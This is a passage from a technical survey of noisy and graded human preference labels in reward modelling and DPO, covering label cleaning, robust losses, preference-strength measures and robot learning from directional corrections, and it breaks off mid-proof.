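For ordinary DPO, flipping 10% of labels by length reduced accuracy more than flipping 40% at random. Accuracy rose slightly when length flips increased to 20%, so the exact figures are probably not reliable, but the difference between the two kinds of error appears at every noise level. Dr. DPO handled random flips better than DPO did, but with many length flips its accuracy fell below 50%, so it ranked more than half of the test pairs in the wrong order. These results revise Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the amount of noise matters but its type does not.

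Cho and colleagues' own method performed better. It gives less weight to pairs whose preference weakens sharply when the model's parameters shift slightly. With 20% of labels flipped at random, 30.1% of the pairs it weighted least had wrong labels, compared with 16.9% of those it weighted most. Its score still fell from 66.8% to 52.0% when the researchers flipped 40% of labels according to length.

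Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on real votes from LMArena and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It scored 8.9% on the safety questions, where guessing would score 25%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe answers rather than merely failed to learn about safety.

### Removing or reversing suspect labels

If developers could find the wrong labels, they could delete or reverse them. In their 2024 study, Wang and colleagues looked for them by training ten reward models on the same HH-RLHF data in different random orders. For about 25% of pairs, the models' average score was higher for the response the rater had rejected. The researchers then compared the score gap, meaning the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, with GPT-4's labels on separate validation data. GPT-4 agreed with the original label for 16.4% of the 500 pairs with the most negative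 gaps, 54.4% of pairs with gaps near zero, and 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gaps.

They then sorted the training data by gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths made them useful for training. *RLTHF* (2025) reports a similar gain in finished language models. It reversed the labels that a reward model rejected (25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a summarisation dataset), and DPO improved the models more with the resulting labels than with the originals.

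A broader comparison favours deleting suspect pairs. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. Their most consistent method marked a label as suspect if most of six public reward models disagreed with it. A separate reward model then gave these average scores to the responses of language models trained with DPO:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
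|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Yeh and Li also tried the 2024 method of ranking pairs by their average reward gap. On HH-RLHF, removing the lowest-ranked pairs raised the score from 6.00 to 6.33, but reversing them lowered it to 5.25. This conflicts with the gains reported in *RLTHF*, so the effect of reversal seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

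A label can look suspect without being flipped. When Yeh and Li read 50 suspect pairs from HelpSteer2, many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products with no information about them. Both responses were often generic or made up, so reversing the label only rewarded a different bad response. Some of the suspect labels were correct.

The two methods that required the researchers to choose how many pairs to delete generally worked best at 20% to 30%, so deleting more isn't always better. A better score also doesn't prove that the deleted labels were wrong, because these datasets have no known right answers. If the reward models that select suspect labels share a bias with the reward model that scores the results, deleting labels that conflict with their scores could strengthen that bias and still look like an improvement. Ranking pairs with reward models trained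 on the same data has a similar weakness, because these models have learned the raters' shared biases and may treat legitimate minority views as mistakes.

Gao and colleagues tried deleting close calls instead. They kept only pairs for which the reward model that defined the true preferences assigned one response at least an 80% probability of being better. This removed over half of the data but improved the trained models when errors were concentrated in close calls. It did not help when labels were flipped at random, because those errors are as common in clear cases as in close ones.

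Reversing labels is safer when developers know which feature misled the raters. For LMArena, Movva and colleagues found the pairs in which one response most clearly refused a request and the other complied with it. Reversing up to 1,000 of these labels raised the reward model's safety accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the benchmark's other tests. The users who cast those votes may have got what they wanted, but the labels were wrong for a developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests.

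### A loss that corrects for random flips

Developers can also keep every label and change the training loss instead. Robust DPO, also called rDPO, does this for random flips with a known rate. Let *L*₁ be the ordinary loss for the recorded label and *L*₂ the loss for the same label reversed. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives it, the corrected loss is:

Corrected loss = [(1 − ε)L₁ − εL₂] / (1 − 2ε)

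Suppose that A is truly better, the current gap in its favour is 1.5, and ε is 0.2. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The ordinary loss is 0.20 for a label that favours A and 1.70 for one that favours B.
2. If the label correctly favours A, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 0.20 − 0.2 × 1.70) / 0.6 = −0.30.
3. If the label has flipped to B, the corrected loss is (0.8 × 1.70 − 0.2 × 0.20) / 0.6 = 2.20.
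4. Correct labels occur 80% of the time and flipped ones 20%, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × 2.20 = 0.20.

That average equals the ordinary loss for a correct label. Over many labels, the effects of the flips cancel out, and training moves the model toward the original gap instead of the shrunken one.

The correction makes individual labels noisier, since the two possible losses are now 2.5 apart instead of 1.5. The corrected loss for a single label also keeps falling as the gap grows in the recorded direction. If each pair has only one label, a model flexible enough to memorise the data can therefore keep widening the gap for every label, including the wrong ones.

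The method also needs a good estimate of the flip rate ε, and it is safer to guess too low than too high. Its target probability is (observed − ε) / (1 − 2ε), the same adjustment that corrects direction accuracy for an imperfect reference. If 74% of labels favour A and the true flip rate is 20%, the target is 90%. Assuming a flip rate of 10% gives 80%, which still removes some of the shrinkage. Assuming 30% gives 110%, which is impossible, and the loss then pushes the gap towards infinity.

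Correcting for a single flip rate can't fix a systematic bias and may make it worse. In the length example, 40% of labels favoured the short answer, although it was better 60% of the time. Correcting for a 20% flip rate gives (0.40 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 33%, which is further from the true 60%.

Label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues used in their 2024 study, adds a small share of the reversed label's loss instead of subtracting it. This discourages the model from becoming too confident in any one label, and it also shrinks the gap further. With 20% flips and 20% smoothing, the flips reduce a true gap of 2.20 to 1.05, and the smoothing then reduces it to 0.59.

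In Yeh and Li's comparison, robust DPO did worse than ordinary DPO on all four uncleaned datasets, averaging 4.24 against 6.00 on HH-RLHF and 5.81 against 6.51 on HelpSteer2. Removing suspect pairs raised its scores on every dataset, but it still scored lower than ordinary DPO trained on the same cleaned data. Poorly chosen settings could explain part of the difference, and the errors in these datasets are also unlikely to be purely random.

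*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair instead of assuming a single flip rate. The estimates use features that include the reward margin, which is the gap between the two responses' rewards under the model being trained. The method alternates between updating these estimates and updating the language model. This suits errors that cluster in certain kinds of pair. But a model that has learned to favour long answers will also give them large margins, so the margin alone can't reveal a bias that most of the labels share.

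## Recording how strong a preference is

Even a dataset with no flipped labels shows only which responses people preferred, not which of those preferences mattered most. Developers need to know this whenever training improves one kind of answer at the expense of another.

### How choices alone can pick the wrong model

Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum's main example, in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compares two models on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error, and model B has slightly better style on the other two prompts:

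| Prompt | Better model | Value of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 |
| First question of style | B | 0.2 |
| Second question of style | B | 0.2 |

If A wins one comparison by 100 and B wins two by a total of 0.4, A is better overall by 99.6. A dataset that records only the winner of each comparison would favour B, because B won more often.

Developers can't always avoid the trade-off by training a model that does well on all three. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with.

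Their proof that no method using only choices can always pick the best available model needs just two models and two prompts, which might look like this:

1. Model A gives the better answer to a medical question, and model B writes the better cover letter.
2. Two developers agree on both points. One runs a health service and prefers A overall. The other runs a recruitment site and prefers B overall.
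3. Because they agree about each prompt, they label every pair the same way, and their datasets are identical.
4. The training method receives the same data from both, so it picks the same model for both. That model is the wrong one for one of them.

More labels of the same kind would not help, since the developers would agree on those too.

The theorem does not show how often this happens. If most improvements are about equally important, counting wins will usually pick the right model. The theorem also assumes that each comparison has a fixed winner. In the Bradley–Terry model, the winner varies, and the reward gap between two responses depends on how often each one wins. These win rates could indicate how large each improvement is if people chose less consistently when less was at stake.

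The score gaps in a Bradley–Terry model often don't reflect how strong a preference is. Nearly everyone would choose a corrected response over one with a typing error or one that recommends a dangerous dose, so the model gives the two pairs similar gaps.

### Ways to measure strength

Raters can state how strong a preference is, or developers can infer it from other evidence:

| Method | What it assumes | How it can fail |
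|---|---|---|
| Graded scale | Raters use the levels in the same way | "Slightly better" means different things to different people |
| Willingness to pay | The amount reflects how much the difference matters | Raters have different incomes and interests |
| Agreement among raters | People agree more when a difference is larger | Nearly everyone agrees about some trivial differences |
| Response time | People choose faster when they have a strong preference | Long texts, fatigue and careless clicking also affect the time |

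The levels of a graded scale have an order but no fixed distance between them. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds graded strengths to DPO and by default spaces the levels equally, so the step from 1 to 2 counts as much as the step from 2 to 3. Raters may not treat these steps as equal, and the strengths in HelpSteer3-Preference differed between vendors.

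Money has a fixed scale, since five dollars is always five times one dollar. But the amount a rater offers for an improvement measures what it is worth to that rater. Someone who will never take a medicine may offer little to correct its dose, while the developer would care a great deal.

Agreement among raters has the same weakness as winning frequency, because it measures how consistently people choose. It is also expensive, since several people must label each pair.

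Response time takes almost no effort to collect. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that people often decide faster when they strongly prefer one option, but also evidence that they sometimes deliberate longest between two options they value highly. Annotators also read at different speeds, so two seconds may be quick for one and slow for another.

People can also compare two preferences and say which is stronger. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) trains on such labels. It uses the reward gap for the weaker preference as a margin in the loss for the stronger one, which encourages the model to give the stronger one a larger gap. Comparing preferences avoids the problem of how people use a scale, but they may have to read two prompts and four responses for each judgment.

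### Tests of willingness to pay

Whitfill and Slocum hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers with labelling experience, and collected over 25,000 judgments on pairs of responses from Anthropic's public data and Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). Labellers marked the better response and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. Whitfill and Slocum reported that entering an amount made each judgment take roughly 6% to 10% longer.

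One labeller would have paid 6.34 to get a full answer about data structures instead of a reply that was only a spreadsheet error message. In another pair, both answers accurately explained the meaning of "nuclear family", and the more formal and informative one was worth only 0.13 more.

The payments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis as evidence that hypothetical and real payments are not very different, but it predates chatbots. Some of the data is not in money, because the researchers also tried asking for values relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Each training pair has a value from only one labeller, and the labellers' agreement on a small separate set was about 67%.

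To make the labellers comparable, the researchers divided each labeller's amounts by the standard deviation of that labeller's amounts. This removes differences due to income, but also any real difference in how much the labellers cared about the answers.

The training method is a version of DPO that minimises the squared difference between the reward gap and the stated amount. On held-out pairs, its reward gaps predicted the stated amounts with 56% less squared error than those from ordinary DPO. The amounts were therefore not pure noise, although the comparison favoured the method trained to predict them.

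A better test measured whether the amounts help to choose between models. The researchers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge each prompt and then say which model they preferred overall. The method that used willingness to pay picked a preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for the method that used only choices.

The methods disagreed in 48 of those cases. Willingness to pay was right in 44 and choices alone in 16. The total exceeds 48 because either answer counted as right when the labeller had no overall preference. The result supports the theorem's practical relevance, but it may be optimistic because the researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising. The 83.3% also suggests that choices alone are often enough.

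With simulated preferences, whose sizes came directly from a reward model, their method achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO. Those strength labels had no errors, so this is close to a best case. Full training of a 7-billion-parameter model on the human data gave mixed results:

| Measure | Choices only | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
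| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The worse result on style is to be expected, because the method prioritizes more important differences. However, most of the scores on the unweighted ranking measures are close to or below the roughly 50% that guessing would achieve.

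The results also depended heavily on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a much weaker penalty, the method that used willingness to pay ranked 65% of pairs correctly and ordinary DPO 50%. With a stronger penalty, both scored 34%. The willingness-to-pay method did at least as well as DPO in each case, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

### ResponseRank

A measure of strength may be too unreliable to use as an exact size and still put preferences in roughly the right order. ResponseRank, Kaufmann and colleagues' training method, uses only that order:

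1. Put comparisons into groups within which the strength measure means the same thing, such as all those labelled by one annotator.
2. Sort the comparisons in each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. With response times, the fastest choice comes first.
3. Add an artificial item, called an anchor, at the bottom of the list and fix its score at 0.
4. Use the reward model to calculate a gap for each comparison, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.
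5. Adjust the reward model to make the recorded order more probable.

Step 5 uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model from pairs to longer rankings. The model fills the ranking from the top. An item's probability of coming next is e raised to its gap, divided by the sum of e raised to the gap for every item not yet placed.

Suppose an annotator had one strong and one weak preference, and the reward model gives them gaps of 2 and 1. The strong preference comes first with probability e² / (e² + e¹ + 1), or 0.67. The weak one then comes ahead of the anchor with probability e¹ / (e¹ + 1), or 0.73. The recorded order therefore has a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49, and the loss is minus its natural logarithm. Other gaps give other losses:

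| Gap for strong preference | Gap for weak preference | Error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | None | 0.72 |
| 1 | 2 | Sizes in the wrong order | 1.53 |
| 2 | −1 | Weak preference in the wrong direction | 1.48 |
| −2 | 1 | Strong preference in the wrong direction | 3.66 |

The anchor penalises wrong directions, because a comparison with a negative gap tends to fall below it. The order of the other items penalises wrong sizes. If a group contains only one comparison, the loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss, so developers can mix labels with and without strengths.

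Kaufmann and colleagues first tested the method on small artificial datasets with simulated response times. In one, annotators worked at different speeds and sometimes chose the worse option. Ranking each annotator's times separately raised the accuracy of predicted choices from 76.9% to 80.8%. Ranking everyone's times together lowered it to 71.0%, which shows that a strength measure can make predictions worse when people use it differently.

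### Scoring size separately from order

Kaufmann and colleagues' measure of size, which ignores direction, is the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC). With *u* for the true values of two responses and *r* for the reward model's scores:

PDC = correlation between |u(A) − u(B)| and |r(A) − r(B)|, across many pairs

A value of 0 means the predicted sizes have no linear relationship to the true ones, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Multiplying every score by the same positive number does not change the value.

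The same calculation works on numerical corrections. Rater A, from the earlier example, always moved the output twice as far as necessary, so the sizes of A's corrections correlate perfectly with the sizes of the needed changes, and A scores 1. Rater B made three exact corrections and two in the wrong direction. The sizes of B's corrections were 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20, and the sizes of the needed changes were 10, 10, 20, 20 and 10, which gives a correlation of 0.67.

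The PDC therefore shows whether someone makes larger changes where larger changes are needed, but it does not detect a habit of overshooting, so evaluators still need the correction ratio for that. They also need direction accuracy, because a rater who reversed every correction would score 1 on the PDC.

On the artificial dataset with errors, the PDC rose from 0.53 with choices alone to 0.68 with ResponseRank. Choices alone also scored 0.53 on a dataset in which the better option always won. How often an option was chosen held no information about preference strength in that dataset, so the reward model must have learned strength by generalising across different pairs. This qualifies Whitfill and Slocum's objection to the Bradley–Terry model, although real preferences may be harder to generalise from than the simulated ones.

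The main obstacle to using the PDC is that nobody knows the true values of real responses. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on a very large dataset and using its scores as the reference for models trained on less data. This could show how efficiently a method learns, but if that model treats typing errors and dangerous doses alike, its scores will too.

### Comparing strength measures on real data

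MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of responses, allows a comparison of several strength measures. Two experts and two ordinary crowdworkers labelled each pair, stated whether each preference was slight or clear, and left a record of how long they took. Kaufmann and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on one randomly chosen label for each pair, adding a different measure of strength each time. They repeated this 30 times with different splits of the data. These are the average scores on RewardBench 2:

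| Information used | Score |
|---|---|
| Choices only (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Choices and rater agreement | 55.6 |
| Choices and stated strength | 53.2 |
| Choices and response time | 47.2 |
| Choices and a random order | 47.7 |

Using annotator agreement raised the score by 3.0 points. It also matched the final score from choices alone with about 30% fewer pairs. But it used far more information, since each agreement score came from all four annotators while the other methods used only one.

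The agreement score also reflected how strong people said their preferences were, with a clear preference counting as 1 and a slight one as 0.5. If two people clearly prefer A, one slightly prefers A and one slightly prefers B, the score for A is (2 + 0.5 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.5. Four slight preferences for A also give 0.5, so the 3.0 points can't be attributed to agreement alone.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tried using the agreement scores directly as probabilities in the Bradley–Terry loss. That gained only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant, so the ranking method seems to have been a better way to use the same information.

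The gain of 0.6 points from stated strength was not significant either (p = 0.414). Strength had only two levels, so the method could rank a clear preference only against a slight one from the same annotator. Slight preferences outnumbered clear ones, so a third of the comparisons were left unpaired and added no information about strength.

Ordering pairs by response time did no better than ordering them at random. Annotators spent part of the recorded time giving reasons and rating other qualities of the responses. The times correlated with the length of the text (0.47) but hardly at all with agreement among raters (−0.05), and grouping pairs by length did not help. Response time might work better where annotators only choose, but this experiment gives no reason to use it for ordinary preference data.

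RewardBench 2 measures whether a reward model ranks the right response first, not how well it identifies which differences matter most. Agreement could improve that score by helping to identify reliable labels, even if it carried no information about importance. So the result is not evidence that agreement solves the problem in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem.

### Graded labels in the training loss

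Developers who have graded labels usually build them into the loss by hand. *Beyond Binary Preferences*, by Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, describes three ways to do so. With *g* for the reward gap in favour of the preferred response and P(g) for the Bradley–Terry probability:

Margin loss = −ln P(g − m)

Scaled loss = −m ln P(g)

Soft-label loss = −p ln P(g) − (1 − p) ln P(−g)

The developer chooses a value for each level of strength. For example, *m* might be 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better", and *p* might be 0.95 and 0.75. If the gap is already 1.5, the losses push it wider with the following force, measured by how fast the loss falls as the gap grows:

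| Loss | "Significantly better" | "Slightly better" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley–Terry | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Margin | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Scaled | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Soft label | 0.13 | −0.07 |

The margin loss favors larger score gaps even for slight preferences. The scaled loss gives strong preferences more influence but sets no target for the size of the gap. The soft-label loss sets a target based on the probability assigned to each preference. If a slight preference is assigned a probability of 0.75, the target gap is 1.10, and the loss would shrink a gap of 1.5.

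*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compared losses that use preference strength with one that ignores it, using the same human labels. On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the ordinary loss and the margin loss both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. When training started from a model already trained on helpfulness ratings, the scaled loss reached 93.7, while the other two did not improve on the starting model. Wang and colleagues cited this comparison when they chose the scaled loss for HelpSteer3-Preference.

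The advantage is small, at 1.2 points, and the margin result shows that adding preference strength does not always help. In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments, scores on the same benchmark had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across repeated runs of the ordinary loss. Scores for the larger model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* may have varied less, but the advantage would be more convincing if it held up over several runs.

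### Learning the distance between levels

All three losses require the developer to decide how much stronger "significantly better" is than "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn this from the training data using ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories. Their method divides the possible reward gaps into ranges and learns the cut points between them along with the reward model.

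Suppose the positive cut points are 0.2, 1 and 2.5, with the same values below zero. Gaps between −0.2 and 0.2 correspond to "about equal", and gaps above 2.5 to "significantly better". Labels vary around these ranges, and the chance of a label below a given cut point is P(cut point − gap). A gap of 1.5 gives these probabilities:

| Label | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | 1 − P(1.0) | 27% |
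| +2 | P(1.0) − P(−0.5) | 35% |
| +1 | P(−0.5) − P(−1.3) | 16% |
| 0 | P(−1.3) − P(−1.7) | 6% |
| Any negative label | P(−1.7) | 15% |

Training maximizes the probability of the recorded labels. It also needs a penalty on large cut points, because otherwise it can keep lowering the loss by increasing the cut points and the gaps together. The method no longer assumes equal spacing, but it assumes that all annotators share the same cut points. That is doubtful, because the two vendors used the HelpSteer3-Preference scale differently.

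Afsharrad and colleagues tested the method with three base models on two HelpSteer datasets. The version with the same cut points on both sides of zero had the highest average RewardBench score in three of the six combinations, and the scaled or soft-label loss did better in the other three.

Those tests compared only losses that use strength. In a separate comparison with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, ordinal regression reduced the number of wrong rankings on RewardBench from 433 to 282, and the average score gap in wrong rankings from 3.8 to 0.5. The drop in errors is the stronger evidence, because the two models' scores may be on different scales and the penalty on large cut points also restrains the gaps. Dividing all of a model's scores by eight would shrink its mistaken gaps by about as much without correcting any rankings.

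The researchers also measured how well the reward models predicted the strength labels. They fitted cut points to the finished baseline models so that these could make predictions too. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the results were:

| Loss | Average error in levels | Exactly right | Within one level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal regression | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| Soft label | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
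| Margin | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| Scaled | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% |

Learning the cut points during training worked much better than adding them afterwards. But two of the baselines did worse than picking one of the seven levels at random, which would be exactly right about 14% of the time. Their low scores may be due more to poorly fitted cut points, which were added after training, than to a lack of information about strength in the models.

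Like weighted kappa, these measures do not fully separate size from direction, so it would help to report the share of correct signs as well.

### When strength labels help

Strength labels can improve a model by showing which improvements matter most and which choices are most likely to be reliable. Whitfill and Slocum's experiment with 401 comparisons supports the first use. The gains on RewardBench are more relevant to the second, since that benchmark counts correct rankings without weighting them by importance.

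Small errors in strength seem to do little harm if the direction is right. Afsharrad and colleagues tested this by moving HelpSteer2 labels up or down one level at random, which can create or remove a tie but can't reverse a preference. Even when they moved every label, the average RewardBench score was 0.846, compared with 0.843 for the original labels.

Replacing labels with random ones did much more damage than one-level errors, because many of the new labels pointed the wrong way. The score fell to 0.757 when half of the labels were random and to 0.532 when all were. But the one-level errors were equally likely to go up or down, so they partly cancelled out. Raters who exaggerated their preferences on only one kind of prompt would be more of a problem.

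A strength label does the most harm when it gives extra weight to a wrong choice. Suppose seven of ten raters correctly call A slightly better, while three wrongly call B significantly better. A majority vote favours A. But if the loss weights slight preferences by 1 and significant ones by 3, A gets a total weight of 7 and B gets 9, so the reward model learns to prefer B. Confident raters are a risk unless they are also more often right.

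Bad measurements can still harm methods that use the order of strengths. In the MultiPref experiments, shuffling half of the agreement scores made ResponseRank worse than training on choices alone. Rankings of only two comparisons were much less sensitive to shuffling than longer ones, but they gained less from accurate scores.

Developers can check strength labels by shuffling the strengths within each rater's work, leaving the choices unchanged, and training again. If the reward model does just as well, the strengths were not adding useful information. The test data should include differences of known importance, because a benchmark that counts only correct rankings could miss the serious errors, such as medical ones, that make strength worth recording.

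## Training from direction alone

Some systems learn what a person wants from the direction of corrections, without using their size. This works because they receive many corrections, each responding to their latest attempt.

Suppose a robot has to learn how far to stay from its user, who wants a distance of 70 cm but says only "closer" or "farther", never by how much. The robot starts with a range of 0 to 100 cm and tries the middle, 50. The user says "farther", which rules out everything below 50. The robot tries 75, and the user says "closer", which leaves 50 to 75. Each answer halves the range, so after ten answers it is about 0.1 cm wide.

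### Cutting away wrong objectives

Jin, Murphey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Human Directional Corrections*, extend this idea to robots that have several things to learn at once. Their robot plans the motion with the lowest cost, where the cost is a weighted sum of features such as joint angles and effort. The person can recognise a good motion but can't state the weights. Learning goes as follows:

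1. The robot picks one set of weights from those still possible and plans the best motion for them.
2. The person watches and presses a key such as "up" or "left". The robot records the direction and the moment.
3. The robot discards every set of weights under which that push would not have been an improvement.
4. It picks new weights from the remainder and tries again.

With *a* for the correction, *w* for a set of weights and *d(w)* for the change to the motion that would lower its cost fastest under those weights, step 3 keeps the weights for which:

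a · d(w) > 0

This product is positive when the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Pushing twice as hard doubles the product but doesn't change its sign, so the sign depends only on direction.

Because the cost is a weighted sum, the condition has a straight boundary in the space of possible weights. The boundary passes through the robot's current guess, since the current motion is the best one for those weights and no small push improves it. If the guess is near the edge of the remaining region, a correction might remove very little of it. Jin and colleagues therefore use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region as the guess. With *r* weights (two or more), each correction then leaves at most 1 − 1/*r* of the remaining volume. Ten corrections leave at most 5.6% of the original volume with four weights, and at most 21% with seven.

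For a simulated pendulum with four weights between 0 and 5, the method is guaranteed to shrink the region to the volume of a four-dimensional cube with sides of 0.2 within 55 corrections. A region of that volume could still be long and thin, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that every weight is close to its true value, but the weights did converge in the simulation.

The guarantee makes several assumptions:

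- The person's true objective is a weighted sum of the features that the developers chose, and its weights lie within the starting range.
- Every correction, or the average of several corrections to the same motion, points towards a lower true cost.
- All the corrections aim at the same motion. Someone who steers the robot left of an obstacle on one attempt and right of it on the next may break this assumption.
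- The robot can calculate how a push would change its motion.

### Comparison with methods that use size

Methods that use a correction's size usually assume that the corrected motion is better than the original. For a single number whose quality depends only on its distance from the reference, this requires the correction to be between 0 and 2 times the needed change. Using direction alone requires only that the correction have the right sign. The difference matters most near the end of learning, when the needed changes are small. If the output should increase by 10, any increase of less than 20 is an improvement, but if it should increase by 0.1, the increase must be less than 0.2.

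Jin and colleagues tested this on the pendulum with simulated corrections of three fixed sizes. They compared their method with the update rule shared by two methods that use the size of a correction, including the one in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (2016).

| Size of every correction | Using size | Using direction only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00125 | Fast, then unstable after about 30 corrections | Converged |
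| 0.001 | Motion converged, but to the wrong weights | Converged |
| 0.0008 | Stable but slow | Converged |

The simulated corrections stayed the same size no matter how close the robot was to the right motion. Real people may push more gently when little needs to change, and a rescaling factor that shrinks over time might also prevent the overshoots. So the test shows that badly chosen sizes can do harm, but it doesn't rule out that sizes can help in other cases.

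A user study gave similar results with real corrections. Seventeen volunteers at Purdue University taught a simulated robot arm to avoid an obstacle and a simulated quadrotor to fly through a gate. They played five rounds of each game with each method, without knowing which method was running. In the method that used the size of corrections, holding a key longer made a larger correction.

| | Arm: direction | Arm: size | Quadrotor: direction | Quadrotor: size |
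|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful rounds | 97.7% | 80.0% | 94% | 82% |
| Corrections per success | 3.7 | 11.2 | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| Failed rounds before steady success | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |

All the differences were statistically significant except the one in the quadrotor's early failures. In a separate test, a novice used three corrections to teach a real quadrotor to fly through a gate.

Ignoring size may not explain the whole advantage. The direction-only method also combines all past corrections to choose its next guess, while the other method adjusts its weights a little after each one. Holding down a key is also an awkward way to express size. A fairer test would make all the corrections given to the other method the same size and change nothing else.

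The same doubt applies to *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which adapted the method to learn safety limits. In a pendulum simulation, the adapted method needed about 12 corrections, compared with about 240 for a method that also used their size. But the main pendulum test simulated each correction as only a plus or minus sign. If the comparison did the same, the size of the corrections gave the other method no useful information.

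### When a correction points the wrong way

A wrong-way correction harms these methods far more than an overshoot does. If the user in the first example mistakenly says "closer" at 50 cm, the robot rules out everything above 50, including the correct distance. The user will then keep saying "farther", and the robot will approach 50 without passing it. Early mistakes do the most harm, since the same mistake on the tenth answer would leave the robot at most about 0.1 cm off.

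Xie and colleagues had 15 people teach a simulated drone and a simulated robot arm to pass through narrow gaps. Participants succeeded in 89.3% of trials in each game, and corrections in the wrong direction were the main cause of failure. In one failed trial, a participant wrongly pressed "up" at the start and could not correct the drone afterwards.

If the true answer is outside the starting range, the robot's guesses move towards the edge of that range, which serves as a warning. But a wrong-way correction can create a false edge inside the range, as at 50 cm, and this check can miss it.

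Jin and colleagues allow for mistakes by averaging several corrections to the same motion before making a cut. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time and makes mistakes independently. Ten cuts based on single corrections will all be right only 11% of the time. Using the majority of five corrections for each cut raises this to 55% but requires 50 corrections. Averaging can also let magnitude affect the result, because one hard push the wrong way can outweigh several gentle pushes the right way. Scaling every correction to the same length before averaging would prevent this.

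Another solution is to rule out reward models more cautiously. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, train robots on preference labels, each of which rules out some possible reward models. They prove that if the system keeps only the reward models that agree with every label, a single flipped label permanently removes the true reward model. Their method allows some disagreement, so with ten labels in a batch and an allowance of 20%, it keeps every reward model that agrees with at least eight.

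In a simulated walking task, flipping 30% of the labels lowered a standard method's score from 444 to 277, while the score of the researchers' method fell only from 459 to 417. Planning with the true reward scored 473. In these tests, the researchers set the allowance for flipped labels to the actual flip rate, which developers would not normally know. Guessing too high seems safer than guessing too low. With 20% of labels flipped, an allowance of 30% made little difference, while an allowance of zero did much worse. But a higher allowance probably requires more labels, because each batch rules out less.

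The guarantee also requires every batch to stay within the allowance. If raters flip 20% of labels independently, about a third of batches of ten will contain more than two flipped labels.

### Coactive learning

Coactive learning never permanently rules anything out, so it can recover from mistakes more easily. Shivaswamy and Joachims introduced it in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (2012). The system shows an output, and the user returns a somewhat better one. For example, a search engine lists pages A, B, C and D, and the user clicks on B and D. The system infers that the user would have preferred the order B, D, A, C, although another order may be better still.

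With *U* for an output's value to the user, the feedback has to satisfy this condition:

U(returned) − U(shown) ≥ α[U(best) − U(shown)] − s

Here α is the share of the possible improvement that the user reliably provides, and it is above 0 and at most 1. The slack, *s*, is zero or more and covers any shortfall. Suppose the output shown is worth 60, the best is worth 100 and α is 0.25. With no slack, the user must return an output worth at least 70. If the user returns one worth 55, the slack is 15.

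If an evaluator measures corrections by value, the correction ratio is the gain divided by the possible gain. The condition without slack therefore means that β never falls below α. No output can be worth more than the best one, so a change that goes too far appears on this scale as a smaller gain or a loss.

Shivaswamy and Joachims's algorithm scores outputs by a weighted sum of their features and shows the one with the highest score. It then adds the features of the output the user returns to its weights and subtracts those of the output it showed. It never receives the values themselves or α. But the update depends on how much the two outputs' features differ, so Jin and colleagues class coactive learning among the methods that use size.

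The measure of success is regret, the value of the best output minus the value of the one shown. After *n* rounds:

Average regret ≤ 2BW / (α√n) + (average slack) / α

*B* is the maximum length of an output's feature vector, and *W* is the length of the true weight vector. The proof has four steps:

1. The system shows the output that its current weights score highest. This limits how much each update can lengthen the weight vector, so after *n* rounds its length is at most 2B√n.
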